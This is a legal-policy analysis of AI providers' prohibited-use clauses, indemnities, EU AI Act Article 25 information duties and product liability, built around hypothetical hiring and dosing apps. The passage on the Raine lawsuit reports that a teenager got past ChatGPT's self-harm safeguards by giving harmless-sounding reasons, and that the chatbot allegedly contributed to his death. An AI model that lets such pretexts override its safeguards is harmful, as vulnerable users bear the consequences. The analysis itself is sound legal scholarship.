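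These indemnities weaken the idea that providers need prohibited-use clauses to pass the cost of claims to their customers. OpenAI's indemnity already covers any claim related to a customer's application, so a breach would add little. A prohibition does more for Anthropic, because a breach extends the indemnity to claims unrelated to the customer's inputs. Either indemnity is worth only as much as the customer can pay. Applicants have not agreed to any of these terms, and liability law determines how far the terms affect their claims.

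### What a breach costs in information

Neither contract has a clause that gives safety information only to compliant customers. The closest is a warranty in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement that its services would match their documentation "when used in accordance with this Agreement". Suppose the documentation gives a maximum document length, but the model ignores the last pages of job applications well below that limit. A firm that had followed the usage policy could complain that OpenAI had broken the warranty, but a firm that had built a forbidden product probably could not. The warranty doesn't oblige OpenAI to document the model's weaknesses in hiring, or to tell either firm about the fault.

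OpenAI promised notice of any update that materially reduced functionality, and customers could then end the contract. This would help if an update removed a feature. It might not cover an update that kept every feature but changed how the model scored older applicants, though that could do the hiring firm's applicants far more harm. OpenAI also disclaimed any guarantee that it would correct defects.

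Providers could promise more. The same agreement allowed customers to request, once a year, a copy of the latest independent audit of OpenAI's security. These audits cover the protection of data and systems, not errors in the model's judgement, but a similar right to a regularly updated list of known failures would fit easily into such a contract. Business customers commonly expect evidence of security from their suppliers, but they may not yet press as hard for evidence about a model's mistakes.

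Anthropic requires customers to tell their own users that factual statements in outputs may be false, incomplete or misleading. This warning covers a known limitation, but it is so general that the hiring firm learns nothing from it about career breaks or the order of applications. Anthropic also leaves customers to judge whether outputs suit their purpose and whether a person should review them.

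A customer that breaches the terms loses access to information mainly through suspension. Both companies may suspend a customer that violates their policies, and a suspended customer can no longer test the model. If a job applicant then complained about an earlier rejection, the hiring firm could not rerun her application with a different date of birth to see whether the score changed. Anthropic may suspend any part of its services, which it defines to include the related documentation. It therefore has a contractual right to withhold documentation from a customer in breach, although it could hardly stop the customer from reading what it had published openly.

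Anthropic's terms make it riskier, even before any suspension, for a customer in breach to ask questions that might reveal its product. Anthropic can ask customers for information, including how they use its services, to check that they are complying with its usage policy, and customers must cooperate with reasonable requests. The terms give customers no matching right to ask Anthropic for information about the model.

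OpenAI once had a better way to tell which customers might need a warning. Until November 2022, it required developers to register their applications, according to the changelog in its usage policies. It then replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring. With such a register, a provider could warn every firm with a hiring tool about a newly discovered fault that affects hiring. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever used its register that way, and firms with forbidden products might have lied on the form.

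Customers can also lose protection against copyright and similar claims. OpenAI's *Business Terms* excluded claims that arose from a customer's breach of the contract. The May 2025 Services Agreement, which replaced those terms, dropped that exclusion. But under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the indemnity for outputs still doesn't apply if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features or restrictions. That gives integrators some reason to leave safeguards on, although the indemnity covers only intellectual property claims, not harm to applicants.

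### Flat bans compared with conditional permissions

If a hiring tool falls under OpenAI's ban on classifying people by personal traits, the firm can legitimately use it only with an exception. OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners after reviewing the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. That review would let both sides discuss where the model fails. But the policy's example is national security work, and OpenAI doesn't promise to consider every request. Davidson and colleagues examined the earlier requirement for approval of such work and found no link to an application process. A small recruiting firm may have little chance of getting an exception.

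Anthropic's policy gives the firm more freedom. It contains prohibitions that apply to everyone, requirements for high-risk uses, and guidelines for certain other uses such as consumer chatbots. Anthropic says it does not categorically exclude any industry, provided customers comply with the policy. According to ConductAtlas's summary, the current high-risk list includes employment, access to healthcare, public benefits and decisions about legal status.

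A firm that meets these conditions keeps its account and its indemnity, and it can describe its hiring tool openly when it asks for help. The duty to disclose the use of AI may also help reveal errors. An applicant who knows that software ranked her has more reason to question a surprising rejection, and her complaint may expose a fault that neither the integrator nor the provider had noticed.

But the obligations fall only on the integrator, which must ensure that a qualified person reviews each recommendation. Anthropic doesn't promise to tell that reviewer what errors to look for. Conditional permission removes the integrator's reason to hide its use of the model, but the provider remains as free to withhold this information as it would be under a ban.

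Anthropic may also suspend an integrator if any of the integrator's users breaks the policy. Suppose the hiring firm tells employers to review every ranking, but one recruiter approves four hundred rejections in ten minutes. The firm may then be in breach despite its instructions. To protect itself, it could record how long recruiters spend on each candidate or require a reason for every rejection. Policy conditions of this kind can improve a product's design, unlike a ban that is ignored.

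OpenAI has recently broadened its main condition. In October 2025 it prohibited automating high-stakes "decisions" without human review. The current policy refers to "actions", which include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's interests. A company whose hiring tool automatically withdrew applicants who missed a deadline might have argued that the tool only carried out a rule and so fell outside the older wording, but the current wording makes that harder to argue.

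Some conditions are more informative to integrators than others. OpenAI still describes its services in general as not intended for diagnosis or treatment, without saying what might go wrong if a medical software company used them that way. For ChatGPT for Healthcare, however, it tells customers not to analyse medical images, genomic sequences or electrocardiogram waveforms. It doesn't explain why or give error rates, but customers at least learn which inputs not to give the model. A condition for hiring could be just as specific, for instance by permitting the model to summarise applications but not to compare candidates who applied in different languages.

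### Private contracts and actual conduct

Large customers may have quite different terms. OpenAI had a separate enterprise agreement for US government buyers in 2024, and its current policy provides for written terms when OpenAI approves an exception. Anthropic allows changes to its commercial terms if both sides sign them. A multinational recruitment company could negotiate advance notice of updates, a named contact for faults or a fixed model version, none of which would appear in the public terms.

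Klyman points out that private contracts can also relax restrictions on use. A weapons manufacturer might negotiate permission for something the published policy forbids, while regulators and the public still assume the provider doesn't allow it. A study of public terms could therefore overstate what a provider forbids and understate what it promises, at least for customers with bargaining power. Small integrators are more likely to have accepted the standard terms.

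The standard terms are also a poor guide to what a provider does voluntarily. AI developers publish model cards and other technical documentation that they have not promised to individual customers, and a hiring firm can read these even if it has broken the usage policy. A provider may also warn customers about a serious fault to keep their business. But it may instead learn of such a fault and tell nobody, and the hiring firm would have little ground for complaint under either company's standard terms.

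## How the EU AI Act lets a restriction end the duty to inform

Legislation may give an integrator a right to warnings that its contract does not. Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, amended in July 2026, would entitle the hiring firm to all three kinds of safety information, unless the provider of its chat assistant had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

### When an integrator takes on a provider's duties

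The Act places most obligations for a high-risk system on its "provider", normally the company that developed it and sells it under its own name. Under Article 25(1), another company takes over that role if it puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. This last rule also covers general-purpose systems, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page.

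The hiring firm falls under the rule on changed purposes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) as a companion to Schnurr's paper, discusses almost the same product. The product's maker becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it has made no technical changes to the chat system. In the Act's terms, the AI company is now the "initial provider" and the hiring firm is the "new provider".

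The firm must then manage the tool's risks, keep technical documentation, arrange human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy. Schnurr notes that the documentation must state how accurate the system is for the groups of people it will assess. The firm must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements, but it can do this itself. Biometrics is the only sensitive purpose listed in the Act that currently involves an outside assessment body, according to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). So the tool may go on sale before anyone outside the firm notices that it wrote the documentation without the AI company's help.

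An employer can also end up in this position without intending to. CERRE describes a company that licenses a chat assistant for all its staff. Its HR staff still rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to systematically compare candidates' skills and experience. It isn't clear whether this changes the assistant's purpose enough to make the employer a provider. If it does, the employer needs the same information as the hiring firm but probably doesn't know it has any right to ask for it.

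Another difficulty is that Article 25(1) covers changes to an AI *system*, whereas many integrators would say they build on a *model*. CERRE treats a tool connected to a chat system through a programming interface as a changed system. An AI company might reply that its interface supplies only the model, and that the hiring firm has built a new system around it. If so, the firm would still be the provider of a high-risk system, but it could not rely on the duty to cooperate in Article 25(2) and would have to rely on other parts of the Act.

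### What the AI company must supply

Once the hiring firm becomes the new provider, the AI company stops being the provider of that specific system. It must still cooperate closely with the firm and supply whatever information, technical access and other assistance the firm needs to meet its obligations. Since the 2026 amendment, this duty expressly includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with a high-risk provider's obligations;
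- known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

These duties depend on what the integrator needs to comply, not on what the AI company normally publishes. If the hiring firm must state how accurate its tool is for older applicants, a document giving only the assistant's average score on general tests would probably not be enough. The duties also seem to continue after launch, because a high-risk provider must monitor its product throughout its life. The firm could therefore argue that it needs to hear about failures the AI company discovers later.

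However, the AI company only has to provide access that the firm can reasonably expect, and Article 25(5) preserves the protection of trade secrets. CERRE notes that nobody has yet settled which documents and forms of access the duty covers, or how confidentiality affects it. A start-up and an AI company could easily disagree about whether "targeted" access means a fixed model version for a month or an ordinary account.

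The AI company also has to know that the new provider exists. CERRE finds no direct duty on a company that changes a system's purpose to tell the original provider. It adds that an AI company with many customers may find it difficult or impossible to monitor everything they build. So the hiring firm will usually have to identify itself and ask for the information, which is risky if its contract forbids the product.

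### How an exclusion ends the duty

The final part of Article 25(2) lifts the duty if the initial provider has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. It doesn't require the provider to check whether customers obey, or to act if they don't. On the wording alone, an AI company could collect monthly fees from a firm whose website advertises applicant ranking and still have no duty to that firm under Article 25(2).

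It is uncertain how clear the statement must be and where it must appear. A prominent sentence in the contract would probably be enough, but the same sentence might not be enough on the ninth page of a policy that the contract only links to. CERRE asks for guidance on this and on whether a provider must back up the statement with technical safeguards, such as a filter that refuses to rank applicants. Article 25(2) also sets no deadline for the statement, so a provider might add it after learning of a popular hiring tool and argue that it owes nothing from then on.

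Current usage policies may not end the duty to inform. OpenAI and Anthropic generally allow AI in employment decisions if a person reviews the result. Under the Act, ranking applicants is normally high-risk even if a recruiter reviews the ranking. A company that permits ranking with human review has therefore hardly ruled out high-risk use, and it would probably have to give hiring firms all three kinds of safety information if it kept those terms. It could end those duties by replacing its conditions with a ban.

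This gives AI companies a reason to ban a use outright rather than allow it under conditions. The result also resembles the one-sided safety rule that worried Laufer and colleagues.

A ban may reduce an AI company's sales. Article 25(2) refers to high-risk systems in general, so a company that forbids hiring tools but allows medical ones may not meet the article's terms. If it had to forbid every high-risk purpose, it would lose honest customers in medicine, education and other fields. It could limit that loss by putting the ban in its standard terms and negotiating exceptions with large customers. A multinational recruitment company would then get documentation and test access, but a two-person start-up, which probably needs them more, would not.

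### How legislators widened both the duty and the exit

Earlier drafts of the Act also let providers exclude high-risk uses, but with safeguards. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a negotiating text that would have made providers of general-purpose systems meet adapted high-risk requirements if their systems could serve high-risk purposes. A provider could avoid this by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions or accompanying information. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it didn't count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that customers might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse also had to take proportionate measures to stop it.

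Under that text, an AI company that knew recruiters were already using its assistant to rank applicants could not have relied on its terms alone. But almost any provider of a general assistant has some reason to expect misuse, so under the good-faith test a strict authority might never have accepted an exclusion, while a lenient one might have accepted nearly all.

In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research group, and other experts rejected the whole approach in a policy brief, *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks, Should Not Be Excluded From the EU's AI Act*. It argued that developers should not be able to give up responsibility through a standard legal disclaimer, because this would leave sole responsibility with customers that lacked the resources, access and ability to deal with all the risks. The brief was an argument rather than a study of how integrators behave, but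 it identified the same gap in knowledge that makes the hiring firm dependent on its supplier.

When legislators adopted the Act in 2024, they kept an exclusion in Article 25(2) but dropped the good-faith test and the duty to act on misuse. The exclusion does less than the Council's version would have done, because a general-purpose system no longer has to meet high-risk requirements in the first place. It only releases the provider from the duty to help whoever makes the system high-risk.

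The Commission's simplification package, proposed in November 2025, left Article 25 unchanged. European Parliament committees then proposed spelling out the three kinds of information and extending the duty to providers of general-purpose models inside high-risk systems. Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45 and largely confirmed the committee text, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026).

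The European Parliament negotiated the final wording with the Council and approved it on 16 June in its resolution *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

| | Article 25(2) in 2024 | Committee proposal, 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
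|---|---|---|---|
| Who must help the new provider | The initial provider of the system | The initial provider, and providers of general-purpose models in high-risk systems | The initial provider of the system |
| Technical documentation | Mentioned only in the exclusion | Enough to assess compliance | Enough to assess compliance, where relevant |
| Known limitations and failure modes | Not mentioned | Those that could affect high-risk uses | Those relevant to the new provider's obligations |
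| Access | Reasonably expected technical access | Reasonable access for testing and validation | Targeted access, including for testing and validation |
| Duty named in the exclusion | Handing over documentation | Handing over documentation | Cooperating and handing over documentation |

The last row matters most to an integrator facing a ban. Before the amendment, *Article 25* stated that a provider that had excluded a use did not fall under "the obligation to hand over the documentation". A hiring firm could have argued that such a provider could keep its documents but still had to warn the firm about failures and let it test. This argument was not strong, because the same sentence began by making the whole paragraph inapplicable. The new wording also mentions the obligation "to cooperate with the new providers", which leaves hardly any room for the argument.

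The amendment has therefore made the duty more useful to integrators who are owed it, because they can now point to a list when a supplier sends them only a brochure. It has also made the exclusion harder to challenge. Legislators gave no reason for either change in the amending law, and none of the 47 introductory paragraphs explaining its aims discusses Article 25. The wider exclusion may have been a concession made in exchange for the more detailed duty, or the drafters may only have wanted the two halves of the paragraph to match.

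### Could an exclusion make the AI company responsible again?

Article 25(2) requires the AI company to cooperate with the hiring firm, and it also releases the company from being the provider of the firm's system. The exclusion begins with the words "This paragraph shall not apply", so a literal reading would remove both the duty and the release. A company that relied on the exclusion would owe the firm no information, but it might remain a provider of the high-risk hiring tool alongside the firm, and so have more obligations than it would have had without the clause it wrote to reduce them.

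The drafting gives this reading some support. Elsewhere in the paragraph, legislators refer specifically to the duty to cooperate as "the obligation laid down in the second subparagraph". They could have used the same phrase to limit the exclusion, but when they rewrote its ending in 2026, they left its broad opening unchanged.

The literal reading is still probably wrong. The exclusion says that the company need not cooperate or hand over documentation, but does not mention the company becoming the provider again. Recital 86 of the original Act, part of the introduction that courts use to interpret it, also treats the two matters separately. It says that a company that is no longer the provider should still cooperate unless it has expressly excluded the change. The company therefore seems to be released from the provider role first, whatever its terms say.

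Even without the release, an authority would have to show that the AI company was the provider of a *hiring* system, although the company never offered its assistant for that purpose and the firm sells the tool under its own name. An integrator could therefore argue from the literal reading but could not rely on it. If the argument succeeded, the AI company would be answerable to the authorities but would still not have to tell the firm anything.

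### Fines and starting dates

Breaches of the duty can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the text of Article 99 reproduced in *Remedies and penalties*. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The amendment added Article 25(2) and Article 25(4), which deals with agreements between suppliers and integrators, to the list of provisions subject to these limits.

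An AI company with annual turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million for refusing to help the hiring firm. A start-up with turnover of €1 million could face at most €30,000 for a similar breach. Authorities must consider the seriousness of the breach and the damage, so a maximum fine for one unanswered email is unlikely. But a company's lawyers will probably suggest adding a sentence to the usage policy if it removes even a small risk of such a fine.

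Different authorities may supervise the two companies. The amendment gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, exclusive responsibility for most systems built on a model developed by the system's provider or another company in the same group. This would generally cover a chat assistant that runs on its maker's own model. A national authority would supervise the hiring tool, because its developer built it on another company's model. If that authority suspected the AI company of withholding information, it could ask the AI Office to look into the matter, and the Office would have up to four months to say whether it intended to act.

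Article 25 does not take effect until 2 December 2027 for AI used in hiring and other listed purposes, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. So there can be no record yet of integrators relying on the duty or of providers avoiding it.

Systems already on the market when the rules begin come under them only after a significant change in design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A firm that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the high-risk obligations for some time. It would have little basis for demanding help under Article 25(2), because the AI company's duty is to help the firm meet those obligations. That might change if the AI company retired the model and the firm had to switch to a new one, since a regulator could treat the switch as a significant change.

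### Documentation that an exclusion does not remove

A separate duty covers general-purpose models and does not depend on whether the integrator's product is high-risk. Under Article 53(1)(b), the provider of such a model must make information available to companies that intend to build it into their own AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, enable them to comply with the Act, and contain at least the items in an annex.

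Article 53(1)(b) makes no exception for a provider that forbids a use. The hiring firm intends to build the model into its tool and will have high-risk obligations, so it has a reasonable claim to the documentation the article requires, even if the usage policy forbids hiring uses. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as posing a systemic risk.

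The minimum contents are modest, however. *Annex XII* requires a general description of the model, including its intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, its usage policy, release date, architecture and licence. The developer must also describe the technical means of integration, the size and format of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. The hiring firm could learn how long an application the model can process, and it would receive the policy that forbids its product. The annex does not expressly require error rates for job applicants or a list of the model's failures in hiring.

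Test results fall under a separate duty in Article 53(1)(a), which requires developers to record how they tested the model and what they found. Developers need only show this record to the AI Office and national authorities on request. An integrator can reasonably argue that it cannot have a "good understanding" of the model's limitations without some of the results. But that argument doesn't give the integrator access to the model for testing, which Article 53(1)(b) doesn't mention.

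Integrators can complain about a model provider that withholds this documentation through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened on 31 July. A complainant must identify itself and explain why it qualifies as an integrator, though the Commission promises to handle complaints confidentially. The hiring firm might still hesitate, because the AI company could recognise it as a customer in breach from its description of the problem. The channel also covers only the rules for models, so the firm would have to take a complaint about Article 25(2) elsewhere.

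### Written agreements, and whether terms of use can rule them out

Article 25(4) may be more useful to the hiring firm. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier of an AI system, model, tool or service within it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The amendment added the words "AI model", which makes clear that model developers count as suppliers. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

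Article 25(4) contains no exclusion like the one in Article 25(2). An AI company could therefore forbid high-risk uses, escape the duty to cooperate as the initial provider, and still have to agree to assist the hiring firm as its supplier. CERRE considers it unclear whether the Act has this effect. If it does, the exclusion achieves much less than it seems to, because the company must still offer broadly the same help under Article 25(4).

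Schnurr argues that suppliers should be able to exclude high-risk uses here as well, in their terms of use or contracts. In his view, the duty should arise only if a supplier has a direct contract with the high-risk provider *covering that system*. An exclusion in the terms would be evidence that no such contract exists. He bases this on the supplier's freedom to conduct a business and on the Act's general approach of reserving the heaviest obligations for the riskiest uses.

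His best example is an AI agent that calls an outside web service, such as a search engine. The search engine's operator may not know that a high-risk system is using it, and could hardly negotiate a written agreement with every developer of such a system. Without some limit, Article 25(4) could impose obligations on much of the internet.

The argument is weaker for the AI company in the hiring example, which has a contract with the firm, bills it every month and supplies the component that ranks applicants. Schnurr proposes that integrators should be able to request more information about components that have more influence on the system's risks, and few components could influence a hiring tool more than the model that scores the applicants. The wording of Article 25(4) also counts against him, because it covers components "used or integrated" in a high-risk system without mentioning the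 purpose of the contract. Legislators wrote an exclusion into only one of the two paragraphs, although they revised both in the same law and made breaches of both subject to the same fines.

Schnurr would still hold a supplier to the duty to inform if it had a contract for the high-risk system and had clearly accepted that use. A company could not rely on its ban on hiring tools if it had advertised its assistant to recruiters, or if its engineers had helped the firm design its ranking instructions.

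This safeguard is narrower than the Council's good-faith test of 2022, under which an exclusion failed if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse. Schnurr's safeguard applies only if the supplier knew of the particular use and accepted it. An AI company that suspected some of its customers were ranking applicants but chose not to investigate could probably keep its exclusion. The safeguard might even discourage monitoring, unless the company was prepared to suspend every customer it found doing this.

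Schnurr notes that the Act does not separately require suppliers to help investigate serious incidents, so any such duty comes from Article 25(4). If terms of use could exclude that paragraph too, a supplier might have no duty to help an integrator find out why its product had harmed someone.

Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the project behind both CERRE papers. Both papers state that their content is the author's alone. Microsoft sells general-purpose AI and would benefit from a wider exclusion, but it is also an OpenAI customer and could need information from OpenAI. The companies' involvement is a reason to read the proposal carefully, but its merits depend on the legal arguments.

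Even if Article 25(4) has no exclusion, a firm in breach of its contract may not be able to rely on it, because asking for the required written agreement would reveal the firm's product. Ignoring the requirement is also risky, because it applies to both sides and the firm could be fined for having no agreement. A law-abiding firm would probably give up on the model, which is the purpose of a prohibited-use clause, but a careless firm could keep selling its tool until an authority asked to see the agreement.

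Official guidance could settle some of these questions. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25, and CERRE reported in June 2026 that the AI Office was still preparing its guidance on the value chain. The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. According to CERRE, these drafts treat the Act's definition of a "safety component" as independent of the definitions in other product laws for AI in regulated products. The AI Office may also publish voluntary model contract terms for Article 25(4).

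### Excluding the whole EU market

A model provider that wants to avoid even the documentation duty in Article 53 can try to keep its model out of the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission's July 2025 guidelines help companies work out, among other things, who is the provider placing a model on the EU market. The guidelines treat an integrator as the provider of the *model* as well if it puts a system containing the model on the EU market even though the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the model's distribution and use there, including in other companies' systems.

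This result is harsher for the integrator than the one under Article 25(2). The hiring firm would have to document how somebody else trained the model, adopt a copyright policy for it and publish a summary of training data it had never seen. It could hardly do any of this without the developer's help, so a firm that took legal advice would almost certainly choose another model.

An exclusion of this kind also costs the developer much more. A company that forbids high-risk uses can still sell general assistants throughout Europe, whereas one that excludes the EU gives up all its sales there. A partial exclusion may not work. For example, Meta's 2024 licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images withheld rights from people living in the EU and companies based there, but allowed end users there to use products containing the models. That doesn't look like a clear exclusion of every system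 intended for the EU market.

Colorado's 2024 AI law took a different approach to forbidden uses, though legislators later postponed it and reopened the debate about its duties. As first passed, it required the developer of a high-risk system to tell the organisations that used it about the system's known or foreseeable limitations, summarise its training data, and explain how it had been tested for discrimination. The developer also had to describe known harmful or inappropriate uses, so the fact that a use was unsuitable did not reduce what customers had to be told. The law exempted some chat assistants with suitable usage policies, but not once they became a substantial factor in decisions such as hiring.

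### The hiring firm with and without an exclusion

Suppose that the hiring firm plans to launch its tool in the EU in March 2028, after the high-risk rules begin to apply, and that its chat assistant counts as a system under Article 25(1).

| | No clear exclusion | High-risk uses clearly excluded |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own high-risk obligations | All apply | All apply |
| General documentation of the model | Yes, under Article 53(1)(b) | Yes, under Article 53(1)(b) |
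| Technical documentation for a high-risk product | Yes, under Article 25(2) | Only if Article 25(4) applies |
| Known failures relevant to hiring | Yes, under Article 25(2) | General limitations under Article 53(1)(b); more only if Article 25(4) applies |
| Access for testing | Yes, under Article 25(2) | Only if Article 25(4) applies |
| Risk to the firm in asking | Low if the contract permits the tool | Suspension for breach of contract |

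Without an exclusion, the firm tells the AI company what it is building and asks for help. The firm learns that the assistant tends to favour applications near the top of a long list, and gets a version of the model that stays unchanged for a month. It runs 5,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the date of birth, finds a gap in the scores, and asks whether the company has seen the same problem elsewhere. The company must discuss the failure, though it may refuse to reveal how it trained the model.

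If the provider excludes the use, the firm can still run the same test through its ordinary account and may find the same gap. But if the provider updates the assistant halfway through, the firm may not be able to tell whether the update or its own instructions caused the gap, and asking the provider would reveal its breach of contract. The firm must still document the tool's accuracy for different groups and declare that the tool meets the Act's requirements. A conscientious firm might decide it can't honestly sign that declaration, but others can sign it anyway because no outside body has to check the tool first.

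The exclusion also affects the applicant, who has never seen the AI company's terms. If an employer rejects her on the basis of the ranking, Article 86 gives her the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. The employer will have to ask the hiring firm, which can pass on only what it could find out about the model.

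## Whether the clause protects the provider in court

A rejected applicant who learns that software ranked her might sue the employer, the hiring firm or the AI company. She never agreed to the AI company's terms, so they don't limit her claim the way they would limit a claim by the hiring firm. A prohibited-use clause helps settle what the hiring firm and the AI company owe each other, but in her lawsuit it is only evidence, which may help either side.

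### Who finally pays a €400,000 claim

Much of product liability law deals with physical injury, so a medical product is a better example here than a hiring tool. Suppose a small firm sells an app that tells patients how much of a medicine to take. The app runs on a chat assistant whose terms forbid medical uses. A patient takes the dose the app suggests, suffers permanent kidney damage and claims €400,000.

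The app firm has paid the AI company €9,000 in fees, and the contract limits the AI company's liability to that amount. The firm's promise to indemnify the AI company has no limit, as in OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms. If courts enforce every term, the companies end up paying the following amounts, excluding legal costs.

| What happens | App firm pays | AI company pays |
|---|---|---|
| The app firm compensates the patient and recovers the full cap | €391,000 | €9,000 |
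| The app firm compensates the patient, but its breach defeats its claim against the AI company | €400,000 | Nothing |
| The AI company compensates the patient, and the app firm honours the indemnity | €400,000 | Nothing |
| The AI company compensates the patient, but the app firm has only €50,000 | €50,000 | €350,000 |

The prohibition itself saves the AI company at most €9,000 here, the difference between the first two rows. The rest of the savings come from the cap and the indemnity, which could provide them even if the contract allowed medical uses. None of these terms helps much once the app firm runs out of money. A company that sells to thousands of small firms therefore has to rely mainly on liability law for protection against large claims by injured people.

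Courts usually enforce liability caps between businesses, with some exceptions. Under section 1668 of California's Civil Code, a company can't contract out of responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. The state's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that the section also bars caps on damages for wilful injury, though companies may cap damages for an ordinary breach of contract. German law doesn't allow a company to exclude liability for intentional harm in advance.

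These exceptions make a false answer riskier for a provider than no answer. If the app firm asked whether the assistant confuses milligrams with micrograms, and one of the provider's employees said no, knowing that it did, the firm could try to defeat the cap by alleging fraud. Its case would be much weaker if it had never asked.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would restrict such contracts. As introduced, it would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers and stop them from using their contracts with deployers to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm. The bill's "deployers" seem to include companies that offer an AI product to others, so the app firm would probably qualify. But a deployer that intentionally misused the product, contrary to its intended use, could face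 liability as if it were the developer. So a clear ban on medical uses would still count against the app firm, and courts would have to decide whether a €9,000 cap was unreasonable.

### Misuse that the provider could foresee

The AI company could offer the clause as evidence that the app firm misused the assistant, that the company had warned against medical uses, or that it had no control over the app. In the United States, the value of that evidence depends mainly on state law, which varies in its details.

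American courts generally don't hold a manufacturer liable for misuse it couldn't reasonably have foreseen, but they do expect it to account for foreseeable misuse. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) cites a 1995 Ohio decision that treats a failure to guard against foreseeable misuse as a possible design defect.

A prohibited-use clause may hurt the AI company in court as much as it helps. It shows that the app firm broke the rules, but a ban on medical uses also shows that the company expected someone to attempt them. The patient's lawyer could quote the ban, then ask why the company hadn't made the assistant refuse to calculate doses. A specific warning about confused units would help the company more, because the company could argue that the app firm knew exactly what to check and sold the app anyway. A firm that reads only "no medical uses" may take it for routine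 legal caution.

OpenAI has relied on its terms of use in a lawsuit over a death, although the user was a consumer, not an integrator. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, according to his parents' *First Amended Complaint*. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, negligence and product liability.

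In its answer, filed that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and argued that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by TechSpot. It pointed to terms that bar under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid users to bypass its safeguards or use it for suicide or self-harm. An NBC News report, reposted by 1001rss as *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, adds that OpenAI cited a term under which people use ChatGPT at their "sole risk". OpenAI also invoked Section 230, a federal law that largely protects online platforms from liability for other people's content. Whether that law covers a chatbot's own replies is unsettled.

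Besides citing its terms, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk for years before he used it. The company's public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), doesn't mention the terms. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Adam's parents say that he easily got past the warnings by giving harmless-sounding reasons for his questions. They also allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

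"Unforeseeable use" is hard to reconcile with terms that name suicide and self-harm. OpenAI can still argue that it didn't foresee the particular way Adam got round its safeguards. But the allegation about copyright blocking suggests that a claimant can answer a prohibited-use clause by showing that the provider could have enforced it technically and didn't. The clause is then evidence of a precaution the provider failed to take.

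No court had resolved these arguments by December 2026. On 30 January, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including *Raine* (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In July, lawyers expected the number of such suits to grow from about two dozen to at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By 1 December, there were 33 coordinated suits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, 2026).

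Even a complete victory for OpenAI in *Raine* would not settle the integrator's case. In *Raine*, the person accused of misuse is also the one who died, and American courts can often reduce compensation for a victim's own fault. The patient with the dosing app did nothing wrong. She followed the app maker's instructions, and the app maker broke the AI company's terms. The AI company would have to persuade the court that this breach relieved it of responsibility, which would again depend largely on whether the AI company could have foreseen the breach.

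### The limited duty of a component supplier

American law gives more protection to companies that supply parts for other companies' products. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of product liability law by the American Law Institute, makes a component supplier liable if the component is defective and causes harm. If the component is sound, the supplier is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, and the integration made that product defective. Without this limit, a company that sells valves or sheet steel would have to study every machine its customers build.

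A general chat assistant, like sheet steel, has many uses, but it is harder to judge whether the assistant is sound, because steel has a stated strength that a buyer can check. If the assistant gives a wrong dose in 3 per cent of answers, the AI company will argue that it never offered a dosing component, while the patient will argue that an assistant that confidently invents a dose is defective in any product.

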